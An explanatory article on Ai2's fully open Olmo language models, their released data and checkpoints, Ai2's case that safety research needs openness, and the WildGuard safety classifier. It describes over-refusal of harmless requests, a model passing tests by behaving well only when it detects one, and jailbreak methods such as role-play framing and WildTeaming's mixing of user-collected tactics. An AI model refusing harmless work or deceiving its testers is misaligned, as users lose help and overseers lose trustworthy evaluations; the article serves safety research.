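# Ai2's Fully Open Olmo Models and the Case for Open Safety Research

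## What Ai2 releases with each Olmo model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit research institute in Seattle that builds language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Its main model family is Olmo, short for "open language model" (written OLMo for the first two generations). When Ai2 releases an Olmo model, it also publishes the text the model learned from, the training code, and copies of the model saved during training. Few developers do this, and Ai2 does it largely because it believes outsiders cannot properly study a model, including its safety, from the finished product alone.

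Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 and funded it through his company Vulcan. His estate later took over the funding. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, another part of Allen's philanthropy. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, Ai2's funding from it now depends on proposals, and this change contributed to several senior departures in 2026. In August 2025, Ai2 announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models for science (Ai2, 2025). The institute had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire.

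### How a language model is made

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights; "7B" in a model's name means it has about seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights in stages. Each stage starts from the file of weights the previous stage produced and ends with a new file.

Pretraining is by far the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Ai2 pretrained the 7B version of Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two shorter stages after that: midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension on 50 or 100 billion tokens that include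 many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since web pages contain both. It has had no systematic training in refusing requests, but Ai2 does include some instruction data in midtraining, so the distinction between a text predictor and an assistant is slightly unclear.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Ai2's method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes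 high-scoring answers more likely. Ai2 mostly uses tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and Olmo 3 extended the method to code and general chat.

Ai2 publishes the model file from each of these steps. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists the chain for the 7B chat version of Olmo 3 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The chain starts with the base model, Olmo-3-1025-7B, followed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO and the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. If the finished model declines a question about drug doses that the SFT model still answers, a researcher can run the same question through the DPO model to see whether preference training or reinforcement learning made the difference.

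Within a stage, checkpoints do the same job on a finer scale. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from Olmo 3's pretraining, from step 0, before the model had learned anything, to step 1,413,814. It also used 12 from midtraining and 9 from the long-document stage. Fewer checkpoints are available from post-training. For the 7B Instruct version of OLMo 2, the same study used all that were available, which were six intermediate checkpoints and the final model.

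The final base model is sometimes an average of several training runs. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that they midtrained the 7B model three times, on 50 billion tokens each time in a different random order, and averaged the three sets of weights. The 13B and 32B models are averages of four runs. Someone tracing a behavior through the files could therefore find that it shifts at the averaging step, which involves no training.

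### Refusal, over-refusal and jailbreaks

Refusal is declining a request. Developers teach it by including harmful prompts, with a polite refusal as the correct response, in the SFT examples and preference pairs. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, usually because it looks like a harmful one. For example, a badly trained assistant may decline to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, because the question resembles one about killing an animal. Refusal and over-refusal have to be measured together, because a model that declined every request would score perfectly on a list of harmful prompts but be useless.

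A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get an answer the model was trained to refuse. For example, it might present the request as a scene in a novel or tell the model to play a character who has no rules. Testers often try thousands of these prompts and cannot read every answer, so they rely on a safety classifier, a second model that labels whether a prompt or answer is harmful, or whether an answer is a refusal. The published refusal rate therefore includes the classifier's errors.

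### What outsiders can find out at each level of access

Many developers keep a model on their own servers and let outsiders send it prompts through a website or an API. Outsiders can then test whether the model will answer a harmful request once someone rewords it, which they can't learn from the developer's description of its safeguards. But the developer can replace the model at any time, and outsiders then can't repeat the test on the old version.

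Researchers can download the weights of an open-weight model, keep an unchanged copy indefinitely, and record the model's activations while it processes a prompt. They can then test whether some internal pattern marks a request as harmful, and whether the model stops refusing when they suppress that pattern. Prompting a model through an interface cannot answer these questions, because it shows only the outputs.

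"Open-weight" releases vary widely in what they include. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first OLMo, reviewed the releases of the time. Mixtral 8x7B came with its weights and a brief report. The developers of the Mosaic Pretrained Transformer described the composition of their dataset but did not release the data, while Falcon's developers released part of theirs. Some open-weight releases also leave out the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese model of the same size as the larger Olmo 3, has no public base version. Outsiders therefore cannot compare that model's behavior before and after post-training.

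A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, and usually with checkpoints and logs. If a model passes a safety test, it may have learned to refuse that kind of request, or its training data may have contained paraphrases of the test's prompts. These are hard to tell apart from the weights alone, but someone with the training data can search it for the paraphrases. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) cites work by Arb Research and several universities on a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks. They used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

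Other developers also release fully open models. The Pythia models of 2023 came with data and checkpoints, as do Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus. The best test of whether such a release is complete is for someone else to try to repeat the training. In October 2026, Ai2 reported that Google had re-created the training run of Olmo 3 7B with its own software and chips, which is good evidence that the published recipe leaves out nothing essential, at least for that run.

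Few others could afford to train Olmo 3 Think 32B from scratch. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. For most laboratories the checkpoints are therefore more useful than the recipe, because a researcher can resume a training run near its end and change only the part being studied.

Full openness does not necessarily extend to the other models whose outputs Olmo is trained on. The post-training data of the first OLMo included answers and preferences that Ai2 had distilled from other models. A researcher might trace a turn of phrase or a habit of refusing back to one of these examples, but explaining why the other model wrote it that way would require studying that model's training data, which may well be secret.

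### Dolma and Dolci, the training data

Dolma is Ai2's pretraining data. The first version had about three trillion tokens. Groeneveld and colleagues count 2.67 trillion, of which a little over four fifths comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest is computer code from GitHub. The remainder is Reddit posts, scientific papers, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia. Ai2 filtered the documents by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, and published the tools it used. *Dolma* (2024), the paper that describes the collection, reports a final check in which a trial model with about a billion weights did better on average than TinyLlama, the most comparable model, and beat it on four of eight tasks.

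Ai2 trained OLMo on a sample of two trillion tokens from Dolma, so a document's presence in Dolma does not prove that the model learned from it. The published files record the training order, which lets researchers reconstruct exactly which documents the model received at each step. For Olmo 3, Ai2 releases both a pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of roughly six trillion that it used for training, in which some documents appear more than once. It also releases a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

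Even so, the data and checkpoints only narrow the search for what caused a behavior. The first OLMo has a checkpoint for every thousand steps, or about four billion tokens, which is between six and seven million documents at Dolma's average document length. If a behavior is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, the cause probably lies in those documents or in earlier training data, and there are too many documents to read. Researchers need training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples caused a given behavior.

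Dolci, released with Olmo 3, is the post-training counterpart to Dolma. It has separate SFT, preference and reinforcement-learning sets for each kind of assistant. These sets are far smaller than Dolma, but they contain most of the data meant to teach the models about refusal.

### The releases so far

Ai2's *Hello OLMo* (2024) announced the first release in February, with more than 500 checkpoints for each model. Ai2's *Release notes* list two interim versions, from April and July 2024. OLMo 2 followed in November 2024, and its largest model, the 32B, came out in March 2025.

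With Olmo 3, Ai2 split the family by purpose. *Olmo 3* describes Think models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models that answer immediately, and RL Zero models that are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or preference pairs. Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 three weeks later, with no new pretraining. It continued the reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model for another 21 days, applied the Instruct recipe to the 32B size, and updated two of the RL Zero models.

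The two releases of 2026 change the architecture. In a standard model, attention layers look back at individual earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation with long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces three out of four of these layers with recurrent ones, which carry a compact running summary instead. The hybrid reached the same score as Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The team kept most other settings the same, so if the two models behave differently, architecture is the first explanation to consider. It isn't the only one, because the batch size in midtraining and the treatment of long documents also changed. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) applies a similar design to five small models with a common recipe.

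| Release | Date | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Published with the weights; licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Feb 2024 | 1B, 7B | 2T (1B), 2.46T (7B) | Dolma, code, logs, 500+ checkpoints per base model, SFT and Instruct versions of the 7B; Apache 2.0 for weights and code | Groeneveld and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Nov 2024 to 2025 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 3.9T (7B), 5T (13B), 6.06T (32B) | Data for all stages, code, logs, thousands of checkpoints, SFT, DPO and Instruct versions; Apache 2.0 where possible | Walsh and colleagues |
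| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Nov and Dec 2025 | 7B, 32B | 5.93T (7B), 5.5T (32B) | Dolma 3, Dolci, code, logs, all intermediate checkpoints, Think, Instruct and RL Zero versions; Apache 2.0 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo Hybrid | Mar 2026 | 7B | 6T | Code, logs, checkpoints, SFT and DPO versions; Apache 2.0 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Olmicro | Nov 2026 | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 0.42T to 5.07T, by size | Data, code, logs, evaluation results, 1,707 checkpoints; base models only | Ai2 |

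Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and share the material, including for profit. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* confirms that Olmo 3 has this licence, and Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, confirms the same for the hybrid. The data can have a different licence. At the 2024 launch, Ai2 released Dolma under its own ImpACT licence, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

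Olmicro is the newest release and needs the least compute to work with. Pretraining its smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight current Nvidia chips, so a university group could repeat the whole run with altered data. But anyone who wants to study refusal in Olmicro has to do the post-training first. The newest reasoning model is still Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and the newest chat model is still Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, both from December 2025. At the 7B size, the latest models with a complete post-training chain are the Think and Instruct models from November 2025, because the published stages of Olmo Hybrid stop at DPO. A successor was in pretraining in October 2026. Ai2 describes it as a hybrid with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's components.

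## Ai2's argument that safety research needs fully open models

Ai2 has given many reasons for publishing its data, code and checkpoints, including scientific method, cost and American competitiveness. The safety argument appears most fully in Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), a short statement from August of that year, six months after the first OLMo. Ai2 does not number its steps there, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

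1. To make a model safe, researchers first have to know what it has learned and how it uses that to form an answer.
2. An interface that returns only the model's outputs cannot show them this.
3. The fixes that people add to closed models are narrow patches, which deal with one behavior at a time and do not last.
4. The problem is too large for any one institute.
5. So developers should publish everything, from the training data to the evaluation methods, and let the whole research community work on safety.

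Ai2 commits only itself to the last step, but one heading in the statement reads "Safety research needs to be done in the open", which is a claim about every developer.

### Do researchers have to know what a model has learned?

Ai2 conflates three kinds of knowledge here: what a model has learned, how it uses its training data to produce a response, and what that data contains. Publishing the training data shows what it contains. Researchers can find out much of what a model has learned by asking it questions. How the model uses its data to produce a particular answer is probably the most important of the three for safety, and it remains hard to establish even when the developer has published everything.

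The premise would be false if developers could make models safe without this knowledge, and in a narrow sense they already do. Groeneveld and colleagues tested the first OLMo on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about minority groups. The base model did so 81.4% of the time, which fell to 14.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.7% after DPO. The team took most of its post-training data from a mix designed for Meta's Llama models, rather than choosing examples based on what OLMo had learned. WildGuard, Ai2's safety classifier, also works without any information about the model whose answers it labels.

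A defender of Ai2 could answer that a good score on a known test is weak evidence of how a model will handle requests nobody has tried, so researchers need to know what the model has learned to be confident that it is safe. This claim is weaker and more plausible. It would be false if tests of a model's outputs reliably predicted its behavior on new kinds of requests, and Ai2 offers no evidence about whether they do. Its opening example, a crude filter that would block a question about killing the lights in a room because of the word "kill", doesn't support the claim either. A filter that takes the whole sentence into account would fix the problem, and nobody needs the model's training data to build one.

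### What an interface can and cannot show

Ai2's second premise is the very strong claim that outsiders with only the output of an API will "never be able to truly learn what the model knows". But a study that Ai2 cites in the same statement learned something about a closed model from API output alone.

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, collected 425,000 passages of text in 17 languages, most of them directly from the web, to test how readily language models continue them with toxic text. They tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 passages per language, generated ten continuations of each passage, and scored these with an automatic toxicity detector. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they could access only through an API. Its average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.197 in the languages with the most text available for training, 0.207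 in the middle group and 0.216 in the group with the least. The differences are small, and the share of passages with at least one toxic continuation does not follow the same order. Still, the study found where a closed model is weaker using only its outputs.

When Jain and colleagues compared base models from many developers, they found almost no relationship between size and toxicity (a correlation of 0.015). These models also differ in training data, which could easily hide an effect of size. The team therefore turned to Pythia, a fully open family in which models of different sizes learned from the same data. In Pythia, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. They could make this comparison only because Pythia's developers had kept the data constant and documented it.

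The premise is therefore easier to defend if it claims only that outputs show what a model does but seldom why. A method that correctly identified the causes of a model's behavior from outputs alone would refute this version. Olmo would be good for testing such a method, because researchers could guess a cause from the outputs and then check the guess against the published data.

The argument also has a gap, because Ai2 contrasts an API with complete openness and does not address open-weight models, whose internal activations anyone can record. If the problem is only that outsiders see a model's outputs and nothing else, releasing the weights would be enough. To justify releasing the data and checkpoints too, Ai2 must argue that they reveal things the weights do not.

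Many researchers study reinforcement learning on open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if this data contained the benchmark's questions, spurious rewards can raise a model's score as much as correct ones. The researchers may then credit their training method with an improvement it didn't cause. For the RL Zero versions of Olmo 3, the team checked the reinforcement-learning data against the pretraining and midtraining data and removed the overlap. Safety test results can be distorted in the same way if the test's prompts were in the training data.

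### Are fixes to closed models only patches?

According to Ai2, companies with closed models develop safety techniques internally and document little about them. Outsiders jailbreak the models and report what they find, and the companies respond without explaining what they changed. Ai2 compares the results to "band-aids".

This claim would be false if a fix for one jailbreak also gave lasting protection against other kinds that nobody had yet shown the developer. Ai2 gives no evidence that such fixes fail to generalize, and it is hard to see how it could have any, since outsiders cannot easily tell how narrow a fix is if the company does not document it.

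Ai2 would also have to show that open safety work does better. Much of that work consists of training on examples too. Ai2 built WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples, using a system that collects attacks devised by real users and reproduces them. A model trained on it could resist only the kinds of attacks in the dataset. Openness does clearly let outsiders see which attacks the dataset covers and then try ones that it doesn't.

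### Is the problem too large for one institute?

In June 2024 Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, presented this premise as a choice between a world where only a handful of people can fix a threat from AI and one with "millions of experts who can jump on the call and solve the problem", according to Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024).

There is now some evidence that outsiders with full access to a model find a fair amount that the developer's own staff missed, which supports Ai2's argument. In a post of November 30, 2026, which opened a week of releases under the title "Beyond the model", Ai2 listed four things that independent researchers had uncovered with its published material: unintended model behaviors (in work with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models), gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of model reasoning, and the reuse of human-written text. The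 unintended behaviors and the medical gaps bear most directly on safety. It is impossible to say whether Ai2's own staff would have found them anyway.

Farhadi's comparison leaves out how a fix reaches users. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. When experts find a flaw in a downloaded model, they can publish a corrected version, but they can't withdraw the old copies. Anyone can also retrain released weights to undo the safety training, a central worry in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

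### From access for researchers to publication for everyone

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that many researchers outside the developer need deep access to the model and its training data, not that everyone else does. A developer could give selected researchers the data and checkpoints under an agreement without publishing either. In a 2023 paper, Elizabeth Seger, director of technology policy at the British think tank Demos, examined other ways to achieve the goals of open release. The paper is the subject of Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*.

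Ai2 has itself arranged for outsiders to work on models before release. UL Research Institutes announced in *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches* that its Digital Safety Research Institute would red-team current and forthcoming versions of OLMo, attacking the models to find their failures. It described the aim as independent assessment before products come out. Assessing a forthcoming model requires some form of access that the public lacks.

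Ai2 could make a good reply, although it does not do so in the statement. When a developer selects the researchers, it can turn away critics or end their access, and other scientists can't repeat the work. The developer also has to judge in advance which projects are worthwhile. Ai2's experience with its Dolma dataset suggests that this would be difficult. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) recounts that within eight months of Dolma's release, people had used it in ways the institute had not expected, such as predicting what data closed models might have learned from. An application form that asked for a safety project on OLMo would probably have excluded that use.

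A more serious gap is that the five steps don't account for the harm publication might do. Groeneveld and colleagues did address this in the OLMo paper's ethics statement, where they acknowledge that people may use the models in unintended and harmful ways. They defend the release on the grounds that openness should also speed up work on reducing such harms, and that a stricter licence for OLMo would not remove the overall risk because comparable models with very permissive licences were already available. The second reason depends on which other models are available, so it has to be reassessed for each release. The August statement omits this reason, which makes its argument weaker.

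### What Ai2 means by a safe model

Ai2 says in the statement that the field has no agreed definition of safe AI. Ai2's own goal has to be inferred from the work it describes there, which includes adding safety examples to post-training, improving synthetic training data, finding the root causes of harmful behavior and making models unlearn it, and automating the search for new jailbreaks. Ai2 also wants broader safety benchmarks. Together, these suggest that it is aiming for an assistant that refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look dangerous, and does both across languages and cultures.

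Ai2 believes models should decline more than just dangerous requests. CoCoNot, a dataset it developed to train models on when to decline, also covers requests for information that a model cannot or should not provide. A model asked about next week's share prices, for example, should say that it cannot answer, and inventing a figure would be a failure even though the request is harmless.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* is Ai2's example of work to cover more languages, though Ai2 concedes that it is only a start. Jain and colleagues used the 17 languages that their toxicity detector supported. The languages they class as "low-resource" are low-resource only compared with the others in the set, and none of the 17 originated in sub-Saharan Africa. For nine languages they found so little toxic text that they had to add machine translations, which make up 16.8% of the dataset. They also found that toxicity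 and unsafety are related but distinct. For example, a polite answer that helps someone commit fraud would pass a toxicity test.

Ai2's statement omits some of the problems that most concern other safety researchers. These include deception, where a model misleads its users or testers; loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system; and dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Ai2 mentions "existential questions" and says it wants benchmarks for unknown risks, but does not elaborate on either.

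Ai2's later texts do not fill this gap. *Research principles*, an undated Ai2 page, gives a shorter version of the same research list: root causes of harm, unlearning, preference data, and synthetic data and automated methods for identifying risks. *Open by design* (2026) describes Ai2's growing work on agents that plan, use tools and act autonomously. Loss of control would be an obvious subject there, but the text goes no further than mentioning "reliable agentic behavior".

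Ai2's argument leaves out deception, which would be its best reason for looking beyond outputs. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass any test that relied on outputs. The argument also leaves out dangerous capabilities, which are the best reason to doubt its conclusion, since a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Refusal is an awkward target for an open developer because it protects people who use the model as Ai2 released it but does little to stop someone who retrains it.

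### How the case for openness changed after 2024

The OLMo paper of February 2024 presented openness mainly as a condition for science, and risk as one of several things for scientists to study. By that summer, safety had become central to the argument. In June, before the August statement, Farhadi told Axios that researchers could not properly evaluate a model's accuracy, reliability or safety without its data, and that the industry would not regain public trust until they could. Legal Tech Monitor's *No More Secrets* (2025) reports his view that safe and beneficial AI depends on full disclosure of a model's architecture, training data and evaluation methods.

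By then, Ai2's policy advice and funding announcements had a different emphasis. In March 2025, Ai2 (2025) recommended that the White House fund open AI development and avoid "burdensome requirements" on it. It appealed to innovation and the American interest, and warned that overregulation would send breakthroughs overseas. When it announced its $152 million award that August, Ai2 said that people cannot inspect models with closed data to make sure they are robust enough for high-stakes uses, but it put as much weight on scientific discovery and US leadership. In the introduction to *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues justify releasing every stage of training by arguing that others can then intervene at any stage and trace the model's reasoning back to its training data.

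In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published in May 2026, its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, says that open models allow a deeper scientific understanding of how these systems work. He also calls making models more reliable a priority, but he does not mention safety. *Open by design*, published six days later, adds that other laboratories need not repeat exploratory work if the developer shares it. Ai2 estimates that this work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. The "Beyond the model" post of November 2026 is closer to the 2024 argument. It presents openness as a way to uncover hidden problems and hold developers to account, but it does not use the word "safety".

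This may reflect the audience more than any change of mind, since Ai2's main project in 2026 is research infrastructure funded by the National Science Foundation. In all these texts, Ai2 argues that outsiders cannot study a black box, but it no longer claims that a model must be understood before it can be made safe. The November 2026 version of the argument is more modest, and Ai2 can cite findings that support it.

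### Who is responsible once a model is out

Ai2 at first tried to control what people did with its releases by means of a licence. Dumas, Nam and colleagues, in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, explain how a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists would rate each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk. The rating took in six kinds of harm:

- discrimination and toxicity
- the exposure of private or hazardous information
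- misinformation
- malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks
- harm to users who trust a chatbot too much
- wider social and environmental damage

The group also considered how novel the release was. A dataset of health records could therefore carry tighter terms than one of public web pages.

According to Ai2's summary, all three licences let people use the material and build on it, subject to a list of banned uses. The low-risk licence also let them share both the original and anything they made from it. The medium-risk licence let them share only what they had made, and the high-risk licence let them share neither. Even the high-risk licence therefore restricted the sharing of material Ai2 had already provided, rather than setting a rule for whether to provide it.

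Dumas and colleagues recognized that such terms are hard to enforce and relied mainly on community norms. Ai2 could publicly name people who broke the rules on use. It also asked anyone who released a derivative for a short report on its intended uses, funding, energy consumption and data sources.

Ai2 released Dolma in August 2023 as a medium-risk dataset. To download it from Hugging Face, people had to give their name, affiliation, location and intended use. Ai2 promised on the dataset's page that anyone who filled in the form and accepted the terms would get access automatically, so it learned who had the data but didn't screen them. In April 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, an ordinary open-data licence that requires only attribution. It said researchers were using the data in varied and unexpected ways that called for more flexible terms, and it applied the new licence to copies people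 already had. The OLMo weights and code were under Apache 2.0, so none of the main components now had a licence that restricted their use.

Two months later, Ai2 moved the list of banned uses into a separate document, its *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), which cover its models, datasets and online services. The guidelines exempt scientific research but otherwise forbid uses such as harassment, fraud, malicious code, political campaigning and social scoring by public authorities. Weapons are not on the list, although Ai2 describes it as illustrative. Ai2 also instructs users to check every output themselves.

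It is unclear how these guidelines bind someone who downloads Olmo, because Olmo's Apache 2.0 license contains no such restrictions. Ai2 reserves the right to end a user's access, which can keep them off its website but has no effect on a model they have already downloaded.

Ai2's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) also put most of the legal risk of its online services on the user. Ai2 provides the services "as is", limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the user's last six months of fees, and requires users to cover its costs if their use leads to a claim. So in practice, Ai2 trains and documents the model, and whoever builds a product with it has to decide whether it is safe enough for that purpose and add any filters.

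Ai2 has an internal Safety Committee and Safety Review Board that review research. In its August 2024 statement, Ai2 says briefly that they hold its work to a high ethical standard, but it does not say who sits on them, what criteria they apply or whether they can stop a release.

Ai2 also does not name a level of capability at which it would withhold a model, whether in that statement, the use guidelines, the research principles or its summary of the ImpACT licences. It comes closest in the guidelines, where it says it may need to adapt some tools for more limited use by the general public while giving researchers broader access. It does not say what would trigger this. The OLMo paper's reasoning suggests a test, whether comparable models are already freely available, but Ai2 has not made that a rule in any of these documents.

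## WildGuard, an open classifier for harmful requests and answers

Ai2 leaves filtering to the people who build products with Olmo, but it offers them a filter, WildGuard. WildGuard is a language model that labels both a user's prompt and an assistant's answer for safety. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) announced it in June 2024 together with the WildJailbreak dataset. Ai2 also uses WildGuard to score its own models, including Olmo, on safety tests.

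### Three labels for each exchange

WildGuard gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the exchanges used to train the classifier, and two of them show why it needs all three labels.

In one example, a user asks how to cut through the noise to find the truth. The assistant declines because the request might involve getting around the protection on confidential information. The correct labels are "harmless" for the prompt, and "refusal" and "harmless" for the answer. A tester who checked only whether the answer was harmful would count this exchange as a success, even though the assistant refused an innocent question.

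Another user asks for a text implying that all Japanese people are workaholics, and the assistant writes an admiring paragraph about a national work ethic. The prompt is labeled harmful, and the answer is labeled harmful and not a refusal. If the assistant had declined, its answer would have been labeled a refusal and not harmful, just like the refusal to the question about noise. A tester would need the prompt label to tell that declining was right this time. The assistant could also have corrected the stereotype with figures on working hours. That answer would be neither a refusal nor harmful, so a tester can't infer the refusal label from the harm label even when the prompt is harmful.

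It can be hard to tell whether an answer is a refusal. The team told its human labellers to count an answer as a refusal even if it declines only part of the request, and as compliance if it starts by refusing but then does what the user asked.

### How Ai2 built it

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with answers. Rao and colleagues generated direct requests and jailbreaks with other models, then added prompts from real users and prompts that paid annotators had written for earlier datasets. The generated items make up about 87% of the total and the real users' prompts only about 2%. Ai2 published the training set and a separate test set together as WildGuardMix.

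The team generated harmful requests from 13 categories of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. It listed specific topics within each category, such as body shaming, and had GPT-4 write requests about them. No category is specifically for weapons, though some requests about weapons would fit under violence or illegal activities. GPT-4 also wrote harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Captain Ahab's social security number.

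The jailbreaks came from WildTeaming, the system behind WildJailbreak. WildTeaming randomly picks two to seven of the tactics collected from real users and rewrites a plain request to use them. The team put harmless requests through the same process because the classifier could otherwise have learned to label every elaborate role-play as harmful.

To collect answers, the team sent each prompt to eight models, including the first OLMo chat model. It added a sentence telling the model to comply or refuse, then used GPT-4 to check whether the model had followed that instruction. An early version of the classifier often mislabelled answers that contained a warning but still helped the user, so the team had GPT-4 write more answers of this kind.

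WildGuard learned what counts as harmful mostly from labels assigned by OpenAI's closed models. GPT-4 labelled the generated answers and the annotators' prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service labelled the prompts from real users. When people checked 500 of GPT-4's labels, they agreed with 92% of those for harmful prompts and 95% of those for refusals, but only 82% of those for harmful answers. Anyone can check the dataset for bad labels, but the public can't inspect the closed models that assigned them.

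The team then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on this data. This took about five hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. WildGuard receives the prompt and answer as text and writes out its three labels. Because the Mistral model is only open-weight, WildGuard is less open than Olmo. Rao and colleagues also tried an OLMo model as the base, and on their own test it came within two points of the Mistral version on all three labels, so Ai2 could have had a fully open classifier with little loss of accuracy.

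The test set, WildGuardTest, consists of 1,725 prompts with answers. Three people labelled each pair, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers. People evidently find it much easier to agree on whether an answer is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. A classifier could match these labels perfectly only by also reproducing the labellers' arbitrary choices.

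### Precision, recall and the results of 2024

Suppose that 100 answers in a test are refusals, and that a classifier labels 90 answers as refusals, 81 of them correctly. Its precision is the share of its refusal labels that are correct, 81 out of 90, or 90%. Its recall is the share of the real refusals that it found, 81 out of 100, or 81%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

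In this example F1 is about 85%. F1 is close to the ordinary average when precision and recall are similar, but falls quickly if either is low. So a classifier can't get a good F1 by labelling almost nothing, which would give it high precision and poor recall.

In 2024, Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with GPT-4, then a leading closed model, and with Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta. On WildGuardTest the F1 scores, in percent, were as follows:

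| Label | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 88.9 | 87.9 | 70.9 |
| Harmful prompt, jailbreak-style prompts only | 85.5 | 81.6 | 46.1 |
| Harmful answer | 75.4 | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| Refusal | 88.6 | 92.4 | 53.8 |
| Refusal, harmful prompts only | 94.0 | 93.9 | 82.2 |

Llama Guard 2 has no refusal label, so the team counted every answer it labelled safe as a refusal and every answer it labelled harmful as compliance. This worked fairly well on harmful prompts, but F1 fell from 82.2 to 53.8 when the test included harmless ones, because helpful answers to harmless questions are safe and so were counted as refusals. A simple search for phrases like "I cannot assist" did better, at 66.3.

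WildGuard had an advantage on WildGuardTest because the test items came from the same generating process as most of its training data. It still beat Llama Guard 2 on public benchmarks by other groups, but its average lead on harmful prompts was 9 points, compared with 18 on WildGuardTest. Rao and colleagues also retrained the classifier without the 1,888 prompts from real users. Its F1 for harmful prompts fell only from 88.9 to 88.7 on WildGuardTest, but it fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts. A good score on WildGuardTest is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works on real users' prompts.

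The team also tried WildGuard as a filter for Tulu 2, an older Ai2 chat model. Without a filter, 79.8% of the harmful jailbreaks in the test succeeded. When WildGuard replaced harmful exchanges with refusals, 2.4% succeeded, and the model refused only 0.4% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 2 reduced the success rate only to 53.1%. WildTeaming produced both the jailbreaks in this test and those in WildGuard's training data, so the filter would probably do worse against other kinds of attacks.

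### Newer classifiers and outside tests

WildGuard is no longer the best open classifier, though how far behind it is depends on the label. Its most direct successor is Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Besides safe and unsafe, Qwen3Guard has a third category, "controversial", for content that some policies would allow and others forbid. Users can treat this category as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

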